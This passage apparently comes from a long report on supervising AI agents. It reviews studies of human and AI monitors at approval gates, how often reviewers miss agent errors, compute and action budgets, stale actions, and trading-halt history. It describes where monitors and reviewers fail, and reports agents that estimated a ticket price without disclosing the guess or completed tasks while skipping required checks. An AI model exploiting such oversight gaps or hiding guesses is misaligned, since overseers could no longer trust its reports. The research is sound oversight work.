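The comparison favoured the extra checks because every pair of runs contained an error. In a run without errors, the checks only add time. If they add about 12 seconds to such a run, as they did when errors came late, they save time overall only when more than about a quarter of runs contain an error. About two thirds of runs would contain one at the simulated agents' per-step accuracies. The model would schedule fewer checks for a more reliable agent, and the saving would shrink.

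This trial varied when people checked, and it measured time, not the catch rate. It also treated lost time as the only harm from a mistake, which is reasonable for an error in a shopping cart but not for a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

### How many errors people find

A well-timed check is useful only if the person finds the error. In a preliminary study, Zhou and colleagues had eight people supervise real agents on five tasks each. In five of the 40 runs, the person failed to identify an error. In three of these, the person saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake, expecting the agent to correct itself later.

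*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people missed far more. Each study had 12 participants, all employees at a large technology firm, who supervised or reviewed an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, take over the browser or change its plan. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at it ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

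The agent in that study already had an approval gate for irreversible actions, but the gate could not have caught the estimated price, because guessing a number is not irreversible. If the agent later asked for approval to buy the passes, the request would show a plausible total without indicating that it was based on a guess.

The other two studies varied the information that reviewers saw about a finished run. In one, people identified 39 per cent of wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they had a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is weak because the tasks differed between the displays. The participants' explanations are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach looked reasonable, even though it had carried out one step badly.

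The last study was better controlled. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. For four answers, they had the agent's ordinary record of actions and screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of assumptions. Both lists were linked to the evidence.

| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
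|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when the person caught the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time when the person missed it | 252 s | 234 s |
| Average confidence when the person missed it (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper does not give the counts of errors caught, but they can be calculated from its averages. By these counts, people found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary record. With the new display, people were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, since the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met.

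People who missed an error had looked for about as long as those who found one, which suggests that many reviewers were looking in the wrong place. They often checked the arithmetic, for instance, and missed a mistake elsewhere. More time might still have helped, because the five-minute limit may have cut some searches short. Finding an error took around four minutes, so a one-minute cancellation window would have closed long before most of these reviewers finished. Reviewing a single pending action should be quicker than reviewing a whole run, unless the mistake lies many steps back.

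An expert working on a familiar subject may do better. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist who directed a team of agents through three sessions at an X-ray facility, which included more than 50 hours of active work. A lead agent passed instructions to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live charts. Afterwards, an automated audit of all their messages traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

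The scientist was the first to catch 20 per cent of the corrected errors in the first session, 9 per cent in the second and 18 per cent in the third. Over all three sessions, the scientist was first to catch 57 of the 392 corrected errors (15 per cent), the lead agent 45 per cent and the specialists 41 per cent. The audit counted only errors that someone noticed, so these figures do not show what share of all errors each participant caught. It also relied on a language model's labels, although the shares of corrections involving several participants changed little when other models checked the labels.

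The scientist often caught faults that the agents missed. In one case, the scientist set a minimum distance of 0.01 millimetres between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then saw on the live map that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, so the setting was having no effect. A specialist agent found and corrected the fault in the code. The study did not compare different paces, so it cannot show whether a slower one would have exposed more such faults. It does suggest that a supervisor should see the results of an agent's actions as well as its requests.

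### An AI supervisor before each irreversible action

A monitoring model can check every action, which few people could do for long. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A supervising model received the work so far and the pending action before each refund, cancellation, e-mail or stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished. It could let the action proceed or, only once per run, replace it with another. It was not told whether the run would fail. These checks were approval gates with an AI reviewer, and a run had 17 of them on average.

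The scoring is unusual because it measures what each intervention achieved. Canale and Soulis restored the simulated shop to its state just before the intervention, made the supervisor's change, and let the original agent continue five times. They then repeated this with the agent's own action. The intervention's effect is the difference between the two success rates, so an intervention that broke a run that would have succeeded scores below zero. They also deducted five points for every intervention, helpful or not, as a penalty for interrupting.

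Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Average gain in success rate on failing runs | Intervened in good runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
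| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but even the best of them raised the success rate on those runs by less than half. Noticing trouble was much easier than repairing it with one action. False alarms did almost no harm, and interventions changed the success rate of good runs by only zero to 0.8 points on average. This was because the supervisor usually issued a refund or sent an e-mail in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the job. A false alarm that stopped a database migration halfway could do much more damage.

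In this test, 71 per cent of runs were failing, far more than most firms would accept from an agent they used. With the same five-point penalty, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still do more good than harm if only one run in 100 were failing, although about eight in nine of its interventions would then be false halts. GPT-6 Luna would do more good than harm only if at least about one run in 20 were failing. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 25 good runs.

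Extra thinking time helps some monitors a great deal and others little. The two leading supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each gate, compared with 1,000 to 1,800 for the others, but these are different models, so the extra reasoning may not be what made them better. A second test, in which models diagnosed the same failures afterwards with the whole run in view, allows a cleaner comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5's repairs raised the success rate by 32 points at one reasoning setting and by 47 points with about 12 times as much reasoning. A similar increase in reasoning raised GPT-6.1 Sol's gain only from 41 to 45 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

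### When to leave the agent alone

Canale and Soulis deliberately chose failures that the agents could not escape alone, keeping a failing run only if the agent succeeded in at most one of five restarts. Many everyday errors are easier to recover from. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and office programs, and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed its airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem one step later, and was back on the airline's site three steps after that.

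Agents made half of their corrections within two steps in the desktop and browser tasks and within three in a separate set of web tasks, although the slowest correction took 78 steps. A supervisor who stopped the agent at every error would have made about half of those interruptions unnecessarily, because the agent would have fixed the error itself. The share of errors that agents fixed in the desktop and browser tasks rose from 46 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66 per cent with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are old by late 2026, and current ones may recover more often.

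This supports waiting only while the agent's steps can be undone, which is true of typing an airport code but not of sending a message. A cancellation window might combine the two approaches. If the harness held an e-mail while the agent kept working, the agent might notice its mistake within a few steps and withdraw the message. None of these trials tested this, and it would not work when the agent needs the result of the action before it can continue.

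Even agents that corrected all their errors completed the task only 60 per cent of the time. The rate was 18 per cent for agents that corrected some of their errors and 21 per cent for those that corrected none. Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any run, so their data cannot show whether early help would have worked better than waiting.

Ideally, a supervisor would step in only for errors that the agent will not fix. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict which errors would last, using the few steps before each one. It identified 59 to 75 per cent of the lasting errors, depending on the agent's model, and about three in ten of its warnings were for errors that the agent later corrected. That may be good enough for deciding when to offer help with a spreadsheet, but the program misses too many lasting errors to be a safeguard for irreversible actions.

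An intervention can also come too early to be useful. GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest live supervisor in Canale and Soulis's test, although it was among the better models at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. Its repairs gained 45 points after the run, compared with 31 live. As a live supervisor it tended to act early, and 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. The agent still had to make the decision, and could repeat its mistake. In 40 per cent of the failing runs, the model intervened before the step it chose to correct after seeing the whole run. A monitor that waits until the agent is about to issue the wrong refund can correct the amount directly.

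### Capping questions instead of actions

Agents also interrupt users to ask about their preferences, and each question takes some of the attention needed for supervision. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested an interruption budget, a limit on how many questions an agent may ask its user in one task. Eight models handled customer-service and shopping requests from simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

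The trial measured the burden on users with a score. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if the agent could have found the answer elsewhere. A language model rated the questions. To check the score, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they made a clear choice, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75 per cent of the time.

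| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Loss of task reward (from 49.4 out of 100) | Share kept of the reward that asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much reward a cap loses, because agents earn much of their reward without asking anything. A cap of one question preserves 86 per cent of the total reward but only half of what questions contribute. Instructing the agents to ask sparingly, without enforcing a cap, reduced the burden by 16 per cent, so a limit in the harness again worked better than one in the prompt.

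An interruption budget can make an agent less safe, because an agent that has used it up carries on without asking, whereas one that has used up its action budget stops. It may then guess, as the browser agent did with the child's ticket price. Zhang and colleagues exempted identity checks and any confirmation required by the shop's or airline's own rules from the budget. Firms that cap questions would need the same exemption for approval gates, or an agent that asks often could use up its budget on trivial questions before it reached a payment.

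A single cap would also suit some models much better than others. On telecom support tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The trial used simulated users, who never get tired or careless, so it could not test whether people answer more carefully when they receive fewer questions. That possible benefit is the main reason to expect an interruption budget to improve supervision.

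### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. An agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise at the same time, while the agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Habitual approval makes this worse, as does the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in operators of automated plants. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which training on people's responses reinforces poor oversight.

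The trials support the complaint that current agents are hard to supervise. Reviewers who had several minutes and a display built for the task still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, and they were more confident in them than reviewers who used the ordinary record. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar behaviour among experienced software developers, who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests. But the scheduled checks show that better design can help. They brought people back into the work at chosen moments, and 77 per cent of participants disagreed that this disrupted them.

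There is much less evidence that supervising an agent impairs the supervisor over time. Most of these trials lasted about an hour or less per person, which is too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. Reviewer fatigue in Turan's simulation is an assumption. People in the dialog experiments did stop reading within minutes, but this showed habituation to one kind of screen rather than a loss of expertise.

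The X-ray sessions are the longest record here, and they show no steady decline in error catching. The scientist caught 12 per cent of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26 per cent in the third. The scientist also wrote more than half of the messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea, and so was actively involved in the work. But the sessions were weeks apart, and they involved only one expert, whose strong interest in the results gave more reason to stay alert than someone who approves invoices every afternoon would have.

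Records of how often users approve or interrupt their agents are not enough to show whether users read the requests they approve. A user who approves 99 requests in 100 may have stopped reading them, or the agent may be right 99 times in 100. To find out which, a firm could occasionally insert a harmless but clearly wrong request over several months and record whether the user rejects it.

AI supervisors like those in Canale and Soulis's test could handle the routine checks, so people would see far fewer requests. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, this would reduce the demands on reviewers' attention but give them even less practice for the difficult cases they still had to review.

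## Agent benchmarks run under tight and loose budgets

Agent benchmarks give the best measurements of how much budgets reduce an agent's capability, because researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with larger or smaller budgets. Nearly all of these benchmarks cap compute, so they measure how much work an agent leaves unfinished when it runs out of tokens or steps, but not how much a firm would lose by capping deletions or e-mails.

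### How a capped run is scored

A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as repairing a program, with a way of checking the results, such as hidden tests. The evaluator may give each run a compute budget, such as a maximum number of tokens or turns. When a run uses up its budget, the harness stops it, and the run counts as a failure unless the agent has already produced a correct result.

Evaluators do not need a separate run for every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave agents very large budgets and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. If κᵢ is that number for run i, and N is the number of runs, then

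success at budget t = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

Suppose four of five runs solve a task, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 12 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate is 40 per cent with a budget of one million tokens, 60 per cent with ten million and 80 per cent with 50 million. Capping the agent at one million tokens instead of 50 million therefore lowers its success rate by 40 percentage points.

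This method assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have done the same things until it ran out, but an agent that knows its budget might act differently. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a task on which a standard agent failed because it searched the web too exhaustively for its small budget. An agent that could see its remaining budget chose fewer, more precise searches and solved the task. Curves from long runs may therefore overstate how much a cap lowers performance when the agent knows about it.

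### What tighter caps cost

McFadyen and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table compares the typical budgets of published evaluations with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain | Success with larger budget |
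|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | not pass or fail |

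The success rates are generous because a run passed if any of its submitted answers was correct. The FrontierMath gain is a rough estimate because it is based on 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

The software gains are small partly because the typical budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. A software team's agents would therefore perform considerably worse under a cap of one million tokens than under a cap of 16 million, which would have almost no effect.

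On HealthBench, even 16,000 tokens were enough. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code it wrote, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

Security work shows a similar contrast. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) worked out how finished runs would have scored with lower budgets. On offensive tasks, which involve breaking into systems, agents explored longer and succeeded more often when they had more money and tokens. On defensive tasks, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, spent less than some of the others. A firm therefore can't safely apply a budget cap chosen for one kind of work to another.

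Agents can solve more offensive security tasks with budgets even larger than those in the table. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from ten million to 50 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of AISI's cyber tests, the performance of all ten models was still rising as they approached 50 million tokens, so even that cap limited their results.

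Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with two million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, which means it loses about five points each time the budget is halved.

With the token limit at 50 million, tokens for the average run cost around $10, and those for the most expensive run cost less than $60. A compute budget still helps protect against runaway spending, but a very tight one may save a few dollars per task and lose the result.

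Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the budget is very small, few runs succeed, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, cost per success falls, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. A firm that wants the most finished work for its money would set the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest.

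Stopping a long run and starting again can also recover some of the loss. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but by less and less. Past a certain point, which varied by system and task, starting a fresh session produced more improvement per token than continuing the old one.

McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the largest budget among ten attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67 to 70 per cent. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the gains are usable only if someone can tell which attempt was right. Restarting is also riskier when the agent acts on the outside world, since ten attempts at paying an invoice could produce ten payments.

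### Why the same cap costs more with newer models

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed AISI's results, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, so the usual caps now cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

Newer models lose more from a tight budget because they can solve longer tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

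Evaluators often express an agent's capability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. AISI uses 80 per cent reliability for its cyber tasks. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The trend across models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget, so tests with the smaller budget understated progress.

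Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They measure the horizon at 50 per cent reliability and mostly on software tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable with AISI's. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

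The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

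At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If AISI's relationship between human time and tokens held, the longest tasks an agent could manage would need five to ten times as many tokens after a year. The increase may be smaller because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models use fewer tokens on some tasks they can already solve. Even so, if a firm never raises its agents' compute budget, they will leave more work unfinished each year if their tasks keep getting longer, but not if they only file invoices.

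### What happens at the cap

The ten-million-token cap seldom ended a run on most of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks. When agents received no feedback on their answers, 34 per cent of TerminalBench runs reached the cap. On the other four benchmarks, 8 per cent or less did, and the remaining runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. A cap does little to lower performance if the agent has stopped producing new answers before reaching it.

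In a benchmark, a run that hits the cap fails, and the evaluator discards the test environment. In real use, the agent might stop after telling a customer about a refund that it has not yet issued. A success rate counts this run as a failure, just like one that stopped before changing anything. Blocking a single action instead of ending the run does not reliably let the agent complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that agents recovered from a blocked action at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never on complex retail tasks.

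### Budgets that crowd out checking

A badly placed budget can also make an agent less safe. The main evidence is *Safe Under Budget?*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, which tested whether web agents behave differently when they have too few opportunities to verify things before acting. The websites ran locally and the same action always had the same result, so chance events on a live site could not explain the differences in behavior. Some tasks came with a policy to follow, some were ambiguous, and some required the agent to verify something first.

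When the budget for verification was too small, agents sometimes reached the end state the task called for without collecting the required evidence. A benchmark that checked only the end state would have counted these runs as successes. The problem was clearest with partial budgets, which let the agent act but not inspect everything relevant to safety.

Suppose the agent clearing out closed accounts should read a customer's order history, invoices and support messages before deleting the record. Four steps are enough for the three reads and the deletion, but an agent limited to three steps can read two of the sources and delete the record anyway. The deletion may well be correct, but only by luck, because the unread source could have shown that the customer was still active.

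*Safe Under Budget?* also tested a remedy called the Budgeted Safety Gate, which keeps the evidence requirements in place before any action with side effects. The gate reduced unsafe completions but made the agent abstain more often when budgets were tight. Some unsafe completions therefore became unfinished tasks, which are usually preferable when the action is irreversible.

The study used a local model with seven billion parameters, far weaker than the models firms use for demanding agent work in late 2026. It shows that a budget can reduce safety, but not how often this would happen with a stronger model, which might plan its checks better.

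If a budget counts both reading a record and deleting one, every check leaves the agent less of the budget for finishing its task. An action budget avoids this conflict because it does not count reading. A firm that also sets a compute budget could reserve part of it for checks.

Agents may still use their checks on the wrong things. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents notes inherited from earlier work and let them verify only two records. When a note presented a constraint as settled, agents checked its origin in about 20% of episodes, compared with about 70% when the experimenters removed the constraint from the note. If the constraint had since been replaced, the agents' decisions still followed the old one in about 75% of episodes.

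Moving one of the two checks to the critical record prevented some of these mistakes without increasing the budget. A harness that requires a particular check before a deletion may therefore help more than one that just allows more checks.

### Whether agents see the cap coming

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can tell when they are going to run out of budget, so that they could ask for more or stop at a safe point. They recorded each agent working without a budget constraint, then replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible, and the researchers compared its answer with what had happened in the recording.

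Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, made these estimates in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The models that completed the most tasks were not reliably the best at estimating. Across models and settings, the correlation between task success and budget awareness was only about 0.35. On the search questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 76 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71 per cent of the time, but Opus's ranges contained the true cost in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for Sonnet's.

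Lin and colleagues suggest that estimating a budget depends on monitoring one's own progress, which is a different skill from solving the problem. Their training experiments fit this only partly. Fine-tuning on examples raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish the puzzle from 25.5 to about 90 per cent, so the model seems to have had much of that ability already. Predicting how much budget it would need was harder, and even after further training, its ranges contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time.

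Every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. In runs that ended in failure, models still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and their assessment dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. By then, an agent migrating a database might not have enough budget left to undo its changes.

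The warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But it would stop only 37 to 58 per cent of the failing runs, so a firm should not rely on the agent to warn that a run is failing. The harness can track the agent's usage and prompt it to wind down while enough budget remains to do so safely.

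### Actions that go stale

Most benchmarks pause the environment until the agent acts, so they don't measure one of the harms of delay. When the environment keeps changing, a delayed action finishes later and can also become wrong before the agent takes it.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at a screenshot, deciding what to do and clicking or typing. In a colour-matching game, one agent chose a cyan swatch. The swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on an orange one. NightWatch, a small program that monitors the screen while the agent thinks, detected the change and discarded the click. The agent then chose again from the current screen and solved the task.

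Su and colleagues call an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but a change on the screen has since made it invalid. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, 17.4 per cent of steps by the stronger of two agents involved a stale action. With NightWatch, this share fell to 8.3 per cent, but task success hardly changed, probably because a stray click on a mostly still desktop is easy to correct.

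NightWatch raised an agent's success rate from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent on 49 web tasks in which the page changes by itself, although a difference of that size could be chance. When Su and colleagues removed only NightWatch's check just before each action, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent, and the success rate fell to 36.1 per cent.

The delay in these tests was the model's own thinking time, and an enforced delay would add to it. In a hypothetical case where the target of an action has a 2 per cent chance of changing each second, 11 per cent of actions would be stale after six seconds of thinking. Adding a 30-second cancellation window would raise that to 52 per cent.

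A delayed action may need rechecking before it runs. If the list of accounts to delete waits 30 minutes for the data manager, a customer on it could place an order in the meantime. Deleting that customer's account would have been correct when the agent proposed it, and perhaps when the manager looked at it, but wrong by the time the harness carried it out. The harness could store the facts the deletion relied on, such as the blank "last order" field, and compare them with the database just before executing. An action that waited overnight at an approval gate needs the same check.

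Such a check can be fast, and NightWatch took only about a quarter of a second before each action, but it has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. Su and colleagues also tested an earlier system, PUSV, which compares the pixels around the target before a click. On the changing web pages, the stronger agent scored 33.3 per cent with PUSV, worse than with no check, mostly because PUSV could not distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that invalidated the click. In the database example, the harness should ignore a customer's new telephone number but stop for a new order.

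### Caps on irreversible actions

None of these benchmarks capped the number of irreversible actions, so a firm cannot use the capability losses measured above to estimate the losses from an action budget.

Lin and colleagues' warehouse experiment comes a little closer, because its budgets cover money, time and storage space that the agent's decisions use. But it tested whether agents could predict how much they would use, and did not measure how much harm a cap would prevent.

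*Dual-Constrained Agentic PPO for Web Agents Under Multi-Cost Budgets* (2026) deals more directly with irreversible actions. It proposes training web agents to stay within budgets for things like interface calls, delay and fees, and penalising them for failures such as an irreversible click, a deleted account or a submitted payment. The penalty trains the agent to avoid these failures, but no outside limit stops it after a fixed number of them.

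No 2026 evaluation appears to have run the same agents with different caps on deletions, payments or messages. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of its customers' tool calls are irreversible, so a cap of a few such actions would probably interrupt little ordinary work, though it would soon stop an agent that sends invoices all day. An evaluator could test this by running each task with caps of, say, 1, 5 and 20 irreversible actions, and counting the tasks the agent finishes and the wrong actions it takes before it stops. The evaluator would also need to inspect what the agent leaves behind when it reaches the cap.

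## The record of trading halts, price limits and speed bumps

Exchanges have paused and capped fast automated traders for years. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops everyone in a market when prices move too far, including traders who have done nothing wrong. Limits inside a trading firm are much closer to an action budget for an AI agent, because they cap what the firm's own systems may send to an exchange.

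### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the US regulators' chronology and adds an analysis of the trades in that market.

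At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was a kind of rate limit, but it allowed faster selling as trading volume rose. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the exchange's own account, mentions a cap of 2,000 contracts on any single order. Traders could enter any number of orders, so the cap did not limit the total they could trade.

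In the next 13 minutes, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. The traders who normally buy and resell within the day could not absorb that many. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Shortly before 2:45, the fastest of them sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. By 2:45:28, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

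At that moment, CME's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points, which was then a little over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

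CME Group points out that the pause began just as the price reached its low for the day, and argues that the pause brought buyers back. As an exchange operator, CME has an interest in that conclusion, but the large seller's behaviour gives it some support. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the end of its selling did not start the recovery.

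A single case cannot show that the pause caused the recovery. The software triggers a pause when buyers have almost disappeared and the price has fallen sharply, which is also when bargain hunters are likely to start buying. The price might therefore have recovered after 2:45:28 without a pause. The fastest traders may also have finished selling by then. Even if the pause did help, the auction that followed may have mattered more than the wait, because it gathered orders from both sides before setting a price. Separating these explanations would require comparing many similar crashes, some with a pause and some without.

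The pause is also weak evidence for giving people time to think, since few traders could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the regulators said the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. CME still uses brief automatic pauses. Databento, a data vendor, documents several in stock-index futures on 9 April 2025, which interrupted traders who were reacting to the real news that the United States was suspending tariffs.

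CME's pause in 2010 covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but orders moved to other exchanges, where the share price reached its low of $39.37 83 seconds later. Accenture briefly traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Twycross and Williamson had a similar problem when they throttled only some machines on a network and a worm spread through the others.

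### Limit Up-Limit Down

Regulators first responded with a trading pause for individual stocks. From June 2010, every US exchange had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The pause began only after someone had traded at the extreme price.

Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, combines a circuit breaker with a price limit, which is meant to prevent the extreme trade as well. It was approved in May 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin*. If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the last five minutes, a 5 per cent band prevents trades below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

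Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied the 1,513 pauses that the two rules caused on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014. Unstable prices trigger these pauses, so to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the price move, the study compared these episodes with large price moves in the same stocks before either rule existed.

The pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price. Traders placed orders against the trend even before a pause, but only when a pause rule was in force, presumably because they knew it would protect them if the price kept moving the same way. They also revised their orders early in the pause. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts. Longer delays also added little in the phishing experiment by Petelka and colleagues, although this may be a coincidence,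 since computers place many of the orders on Nasdaq.

The pauses did not calm the market. Volatility and trading volume were higher than in the comparison episodes, both before the pause and for up to 30 minutes afterwards. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading more expensive. Limit Up-Limit Down caused pauses more often than the earlier rule did, with 1,113 in about 15 months compared with 400 in nearly three years.

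### 24 August 2015

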